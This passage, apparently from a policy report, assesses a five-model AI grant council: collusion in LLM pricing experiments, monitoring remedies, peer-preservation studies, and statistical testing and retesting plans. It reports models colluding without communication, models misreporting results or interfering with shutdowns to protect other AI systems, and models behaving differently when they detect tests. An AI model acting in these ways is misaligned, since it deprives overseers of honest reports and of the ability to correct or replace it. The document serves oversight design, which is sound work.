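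Lee's markets also show how hard it is to separate collusion from a focal point. In four of the twenty uniform Gemini markets, all prices stayed at the opening $3.00, which was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. They had settled on a focal point that reduced their own profits, but anybody looking only at the high prices would have suspected a cartel. Even in the profitable markets, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about a fifth of the time after round 30. Their prices seem to have stayed high largely because the sellers stopped adjusting them, and less because they feared retaliation.

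### Bans and fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a different market and also found that mixing developers doesn't reliably reduce collusion. Two firms decided how much to make of two products, and could collude by dividing the market so that each specialized in one product. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). Pairs of the same model, from OpenAI, Google or xAI, averaged between 2.80 and 3.20, while pairs from different developers averaged between 2.93 and 3.60.

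They then tested two remedies in 90 runs each. A written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions reduced severe collusion only from 50% to 44% of runs. When a program watched the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

The fines may have worked less well than they appeared to, because the program fined firms for specialization and market concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to grade collusion. Firms could therefore improve their grade without competing much harder. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines account for part of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to get around fixed thresholds.

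The evidence on written bans is contradictory. In Keppo and colleagues' market, two patient sellers running on GPT-5 mini priced 57% above the competitive level. When instructed to avoid collusion, they priced 29% below that level, barely above cost. In the two-product market, the average grade of two firms running on the same model rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. A ministry can easily add a ban to its members' instructions, but it has to test whether the ban works.

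The monitoring program's warning signs are easier to adapt. It looked for firms that changed course in the same direction at the same time, differences between firms that shrank and stayed small, and specialization. In a council, the auditor could look for several members becoming more lenient in the same month, proposed amounts that move closer together, or members that each favour a different contractor. None of these signs proves collusion, so the auditor should use them only to choose which cases to run again. Two developers may have released updates in the same month, or the applications may have improved.

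### What members would have to gain

All these sellers had instructions to maximize profit, and higher prices bring more profit. A council member voting on a heating grant gains nothing from either outcome. Sellers also meet the same rivals for hundreds of rounds and can usually see their prices, while members of a well-designed council can't observe each other at all. The price increases therefore can't show how often a council would collude, but they do show that models can keep coordinating without exchanging messages when they have a common reason to.

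The ministry could accidentally create such a reason by replacing members whose decisions lead to many appeals and saying so in their instructions. A school that gets no money may appeal, but one that gets too much won't, so all five members could keep their seats by approving nearly everything, without needing to know what the others were doing. Scoring members against past applications with known answers avoids this, because a wrongful approval then counts against a member as much as a wrongful refusal.

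Members might also share an interest in decisions about the council itself, such as how often the ministry audits it or whether the ministry replaces a member. The pricing experiments are most relevant to votes on these matters, and there is also more direct evidence about such votes.

### Votes on replacing a member

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In several tests, a model had to evaluate another AI system that would be shut down if it did badly. All eight models sometimes protected the other system, unasked and against their instructions, for example by misreporting its results or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99%, for systems they had previously worked well with, but they also protected systems that had been uncooperative.

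Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers suggest models may be imitating the way people protect each other, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. They also mention "something resembling AI solidarity" and warn that such models could be reluctant to recommend a shutdown or report a failure, which a council would need its members to do if one of them became unreliable.

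Other researchers have questioned how much such experiments reveal about ordinary use. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team traced self-preservation in earlier tests to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without such language, the risk dropped to almost nothing. Song, one of the peer-preservation researchers, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

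A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), supports the main finding but not the idea that the models act out of solidarity. It repeated the tests on five of the models and mostly found effects in the same direction, though some rates differed greatly, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. When a further test replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI system. This looks more like leniency towards anyone who would suffer from a bad report than loyalty to other AIs.

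For a ministry, leniency is almost as bad as collusion. Suppose a member has clearly failed its yearly test, and the other four vote on whether to replace it, which takes three votes. If each of the four wrongly votes to keep it 5% of the time, independently, the failed member survives 1.4% of the votes. If a lenient disposition raises that 5% to 40%, the member survives 52% of the votes. This can happen without coordination, so sealed votes don't prevent it. In the terms used above, it is closer to a shared error than to collusion, although it protects the members against the ministry.

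Choosing members from different developers helps only if some of them lack the protective disposition. All eight models showed it, but in different ways. In the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. The Claude models in particular sometimes refused the replication's task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal harms a council much less than an inflated mark, because the ministry can see it and ask someone else.

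The ministry can measure this leniency by giving members the same test results under different descriptions. One could say that the results come from an AI model that the ministry will replace if it fails, and another that they come from a model that will stay regardless. If a member gives higher marks when replacement is at stake, its judgement on whether to replace models is unreliable. The safest course is not to let members vote on each other at all. The audit office can instead decide who stays by applying a fixed formula to each member's recorded mistakes.

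### Conditions that favour or hinder collusion

Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier or harder, adapted from an earlier report on superintelligent systems that answer questions. It argues that designers can easily arrange the conditions that make collusion hard. The table applies the listed conditions to the grant council.

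| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The grant council |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Only five members |
| A plan that works even if some don't take part | A plan that fails unless everyone takes part | Three of five are enough for a majority |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Different developers, but overlapping training text and one common goal |
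| Free communication | Few, limited channels | No channel if votes are sealed |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions with little to observe | Many decisions, but members needn't see earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | Little knowledge of them | Members needn't know that they belong to a council |

The first two conditions favour collusion in any small council that decides by majority. Adding members would help a little, but there are few developers to choose from. If decisions had to be unanimous, colluding members would need all five votes to approve anything, but any one member could also block a decision.

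Recent experiments suggest that using different models protects against collusion less than Drexler argues. In the market experiments, using models from different developers made little difference on average, and all eight models in the peer-preservation tests showed the same tendency to some degree. But Drexler also calls for opposed goals, and Keppo and colleagues' results support this, since collusion weakened when one seller pursued only immediate profit. Council members normally share the same goal, but the ministry could add a non-voting model whose only task is to find approvals that break the fund's rules and send each documented finding to an official. A majority could then approve an ineligible school only if that model also failed to object. The model would raise false alarms, so the official would need time to check them.

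The ministry has the most control over communication, observation and knowledge, and the precautions are easy to take. It can seal the votes, start each case without any memory of earlier ones, and avoid mentioning the council in the members' instructions. Publishing the votes after each funding round weakens these precautions somewhat, because a member that can search the web could look up how the others voted last time, and a later version of a model might learn it from its training text. The ministry can prevent the searches by cutting off members' web access while they judge applications. It can't stop later versions from learning about the votes in training, but a model that learns of them a year later would find it hard to retaliate.

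## A worked assessment of a five-model council

The ministry should test the council on past applications with known answers before giving it any authority, and should decide what result would be good enough. The council and test results below are invented, but the calculations would work the same way for a real council.

### The result of the test

Auditors establish the right decision for 2,000 past applications without seeing any model's vote. The five members then judge all 2,000 separately.

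| Members wrong | Cases | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,640 | Right, unanimous |
| One | 150 | Right |
| Two | 70 | Right |
| Three | 50 | Wrong |
| Four | 40 | Wrong |
| Five | 50 | Wrong, unanimous |

The members cast 10,000 votes and got 850 wrong, so their mean error rate was 8.5%. The majority was wrong in 140 cases, or 7.0%. Five independent members with that mean error rate would have produced a wrong majority in about 0.5% of cases.

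On average, both members of a pair were wrong in 96 cases. If we treat the members' error rates as equal, the formulas introduced earlier give a mean phi of about 0.52 and about 1.6 effective votes. Kohli advises caution when a panel has fewer than half as many effective votes as members, and this council has less than a third. But a council of five falls below that threshold whenever its mean phi is above 0.25, which would be the case in nearly all the studies described earlier. The panel in *SynthAVE* fell far below it and still beat each of its judges, so a low ratio is a reason to examine a council more closely, but not to reject it.

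The council was unanimous in 1,690 cases and wrong in 50 of them, or 3.0%. In the 310 divided cases, the majority was wrong 29% of the time. Kohli's panel showed a similar pattern on a harder task. Its majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items but only 63.1% of the rest.

### Is the best member really better?

The best single member, A, made 120 errors (6.0%), 20 fewer than the council. To test whether this difference is luck, the ministry should look only at the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong. Suppose A was right and the council wrong in 45 cases, and the reverse in 25. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends for comparing two versions of an AI agent on the same cases. With counts of 60 and 40, the difference would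 still be 20 cases, but the probability would be about 6%. The ministry therefore has to keep the individual votes, because the two error rates aren't enough to run the test.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how many cases such a comparison needs. For two deciders that each judge every case once, it comes to roughly:

Cases needed = 7.85 × *d* / δ²

Here *d* is the share of cases in which exactly one of the two is wrong, and δ is the smallest difference in error rates that the ministry wants to detect. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *d* is 3.5%, the ministry needs about 2,700 cases to detect a difference of one percentage point and about 11,000 to detect half a point. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies that test AI, recommends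 this kind of calculation where possible and doesn't set a fixed number of cases.

If the ministry has to choose between the council's majority and member A, these results favour A.

### Sending the divided cases to officials

The council looks much better if officials decide the 310 divided cases. If the officials are wrong 5% of the time, they make about 15 errors. Adding the 50 unanimous errors gives a total error rate of about 3.3%, little more than half of A's.

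But A had no help from officials. In a fair comparison, A would also refer the 310 cases it is least confident about to officials. It would match the council if those cases contained 70 of its 120 errors. A random 310 cases would contain about 19 of them.

The council sets this standard because it splits on exactly 70 of the cases A gets wrong. When the council is unanimous, its decision is the same as A's, so using the council amounts to following A unless another member disagrees. The ministry needs to know whether four other models detect A's mistakes better than A's own confidence does.

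Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared two warning signs: how uncertain a model was about its own answer, and how surprising a second model found that answer. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On a broad set of exam questions, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73 and the first model's uncertainty 0.59. On trivia questions, a model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better, scoring as high as 0.885. To catch 70 of its 120 errors, A would need a sign that scores about 0.83, assuming the sign's values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Gorbett and Jana tested only small models and didn't use votes, so their results are not conclusive for this council.

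The ministry can settle it by recording A's confidence in all 2,000 cases, for instance as the share of ten runs that give the same answer. It should then take the 310 cases with the lowest confidence, rather than let A choose which to pass on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that eight models differed widely in how readily they escalated. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, still escalated about half the time when its accuracy was 92%. The ministry also needs officials' decisions on both sets of 310 cases, made without seeing the known answers.

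The 5% error rate for officials may be too low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with each other most on texts that also divide people. If officials were wrong on 20% of the divided cases, the total error rate would be 5.6%. If they were wrong on more than about 22.6%, the council with officials would do worse than A without them.

If officials also checked a random tenth of the unanimous decisions, they would find about five of the 50 errors among them, which is enough to estimate how common such errors are but not to prevent most of them.

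### Removing one member at a time

The ministry can use the recorded votes to see how the council would have done without each member. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them raised accuracy. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

Removing one member from a council of five can change the majority decision only when the vote splits 3–2, which happened in 120 cases. Suppose the weakest member, E, voted with the majority in 45 of the 50 wrong 3–2 decisions and 20 of the 70 right ones. Without E, those 65 cases become ties. If a coin toss settles them, the majority's error rate falls from 7.0% to 6.4%, which is still higher than A's.

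E might still be useful for catching errors that the other four members all make, but it could mostly be creating work for officials. Suppose E was the only member wrong in 60 cases and the only member right in 4. Without E, officials would have 64 fewer cases to decide, and the total error rate would stay at about 3.3%.

Replacing a member can be better than removing one. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. They removed judges ranked among the six most accurate and added judges ranked 15th or lower. The gain came from removing strong judges that duplicated each other. The ministry should confirm the best swap on fresh cases, as with any council chosen by its test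 results.

### What 2,000 cases can't rule out

Suppose the ministry defines a disaster as paying more than €500,000 to an ineligible applicant, and the council caused none in the test. The true rate could still be above zero. If disasters happen with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

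(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, after 2,000 cases without a disaster, the ministry can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 0.15%. If the fund decides 2,000 applications a year, that still allows for about three disasters a year.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explained it to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

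Safety engineers have published the most specific guidance on how many cases to test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international standard IEC 61508. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the table requires 3,000 uses without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support such a claim.

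*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test can also miss a danger because it covers far fewer cases than the system will later handle. If the true rate is one disaster in 2,000 cases, a test of 2,000 cases has a 37% chance of finding no disasters, but the ministry should expect about ten over 20,000 real decisions.

### When future cases differ from past ones

All these limits assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Bishop and Povyakalo list this among IEC 61508's conditions, along with independent test runs and a reliable way to recognize a failure. A grant council can easily violate all three, because the mix of applications changes, a single consultant may have written fifty nearly identical ones, and the auditors' answers may contain mistakes.

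Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test cases were for heat pumps, and the council was wrong on 25% of those and 5% of the rest, which gives the overall error rate of 7.0%. If a new subsidy raises heat pumps' share of cases to 40%, the error rate will rise to 13% even if the models don't change. The ministry can calculate this in advance by weighting the error rate for each type of case by its expected share, a method that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends when test cases don't match the expected mix.

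Rare types of case have an even larger effect on the disaster limit. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example of a system that passes 3,000 tests, only six of which cover one rare type of event. The failure rate is then below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But if that type's share of events rises by ten percentage points, the limit rises to about 4%, because six tests provide almost no evidence about it. Another 300 tests of that type lower the limit to about 0.2%. The ministry should therefore run more tests on types of case that are likely to become common, even if they were rare in the past.

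Daniels and Tudor think such statistics often give false confidence in software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. A change in the fund's rules could expose a hidden fault in a council in the same way, so the ministry should test the council on each new rule separately before the rule takes effect.

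### Planted test cases

Past applications may contain very few frauds or manipulated files, so the audit office can write test applications that each contain a known trap, such as an expired quote, a building the applicant doesn't own or a hidden instruction to the models. If the council handles 30 out of 30 traps of one kind correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate for similar traps. With 300 out of 300, the bound would be about 1%. A determined applicant may still find a trick that the auditors didn't think of.

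The audit office can keep planting such cases after the council starts work. It knows the right answers from the start, so it doesn't have to wait eighteen months to learn whether a project succeeded. The payment office needs a sealed list of the planted cases so that it doesn't pay them, but the operator shouldn't have the list. The audit office can also use the planted cases that reach officials to check whether the officials' assumed 5% error rate is realistic.

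The planted files have to look ordinary. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when the input contains signs of a test, and that a model may detect those signs without mentioning them. The audit office could make the files from real applications, changing one fact in each.

### Retesting after an update

Developers can change a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic described faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4, including one that misdirected up to 16% of requests. In the paper's own small test of Claude models, one model's database code passed every check one day and failed one the next. The ministry should therefore rerun part of its test regularly, even when no developer has announced an update.

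*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in which the old and new versions reach different outcomes. Some votes will change by chance, so the ministry should first run the old version twice and count how many differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares a model with itself.

An update can improve a member and still make the council worse. Suppose a new version of member C corrects 35 errors and makes 25 new ones, which lowers C's error rate by half a percentage point. If C was the only member wrong in the 35 corrected cases, the council had already decided them correctly and gains nothing. If two other members were already wrong in the 25 cases that C now gets wrong, C's vote creates 25 more wrong majorities, and the council's error rate rises from 7.0% to 8.25%. The ministry therefore has to recount the council's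 errors as well as C's.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version or prompts change, or after a major change to the documents the model uses. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds that every failure found in use should become a new test case, and that nobody should delete a failing case to get a version approved. For safety rules, it requires a version to pass every one of several runs. *RADE* also calls for fresh cases, to catch versions that do well only on the old ones.

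The count of cases without a disaster also restarts with each new version, according to Daniels and Tudor. A ministry that relied only on live decisions might never reach 3,000 before another member changed, so it needs a large stored set of cases that it can rerun in a few hours.

The ministry and the audit office can agree on the procedure beforehand. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), offers an example for AI medical devices. The maker of a device describes its planned changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

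### Setting the standard before the test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that none of the major AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, specifies an acceptable failure rate. It proposes that a public authority set the rate first and testers check it afterwards, as in aviation. A ministry that chose its limits after seeing the results could easily choose limits its council had already met.

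Results near a limit need a third verdict besides pass and fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) calls a result inconclusive when its confidence interval includes the limit. In the invented test, the 3.0% error rate among unanimous decisions has a 95% interval of about 2.2% to 3.9%. The council would fail if the limit were 2%, but a 3% limit would make the result inconclusive, and the ministry would need more cases.

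The table gives one possible set of limits for the grant fund. Under advisory use, officials decide every application and can read the votes. Under limited authority, the council's unanimous decisions take effect for small grants that the ministry can recover, and officials decide the rest. A council must meet every condition in the last column to get limited authority, and any result in the rejection column rules the council out. The invented council qualifies for advisory use at most, and only if the missing tests don't lead to rejection.

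| What the ministry measures | Rejection | Advisory use | Limited authority | The invented council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error with officials, compared with the best member escalating equally many cases | Clearly higher | No clear difference | Clearly lower | 3.3%, but no data on A's confidence |
| Error rate among unanimous decisions (95% interval) | Entirely above 5% | Any other result | Entirely below 2% | 2.2% to 3.9% |
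| Disasters in representative past cases | One or more | None in fewer than 3,000 | None in 3,000 or more | None in 2,000 |
| Planted cases of each important kind that the council gets wrong | More than 10% | Up to 10%, or too few tested | None in 300 | Not yet tested |
| Control over updates | Nobody can tell which version voted | The ministry retests after the update | Each new version passes the retest before it votes | Not yet arranged |
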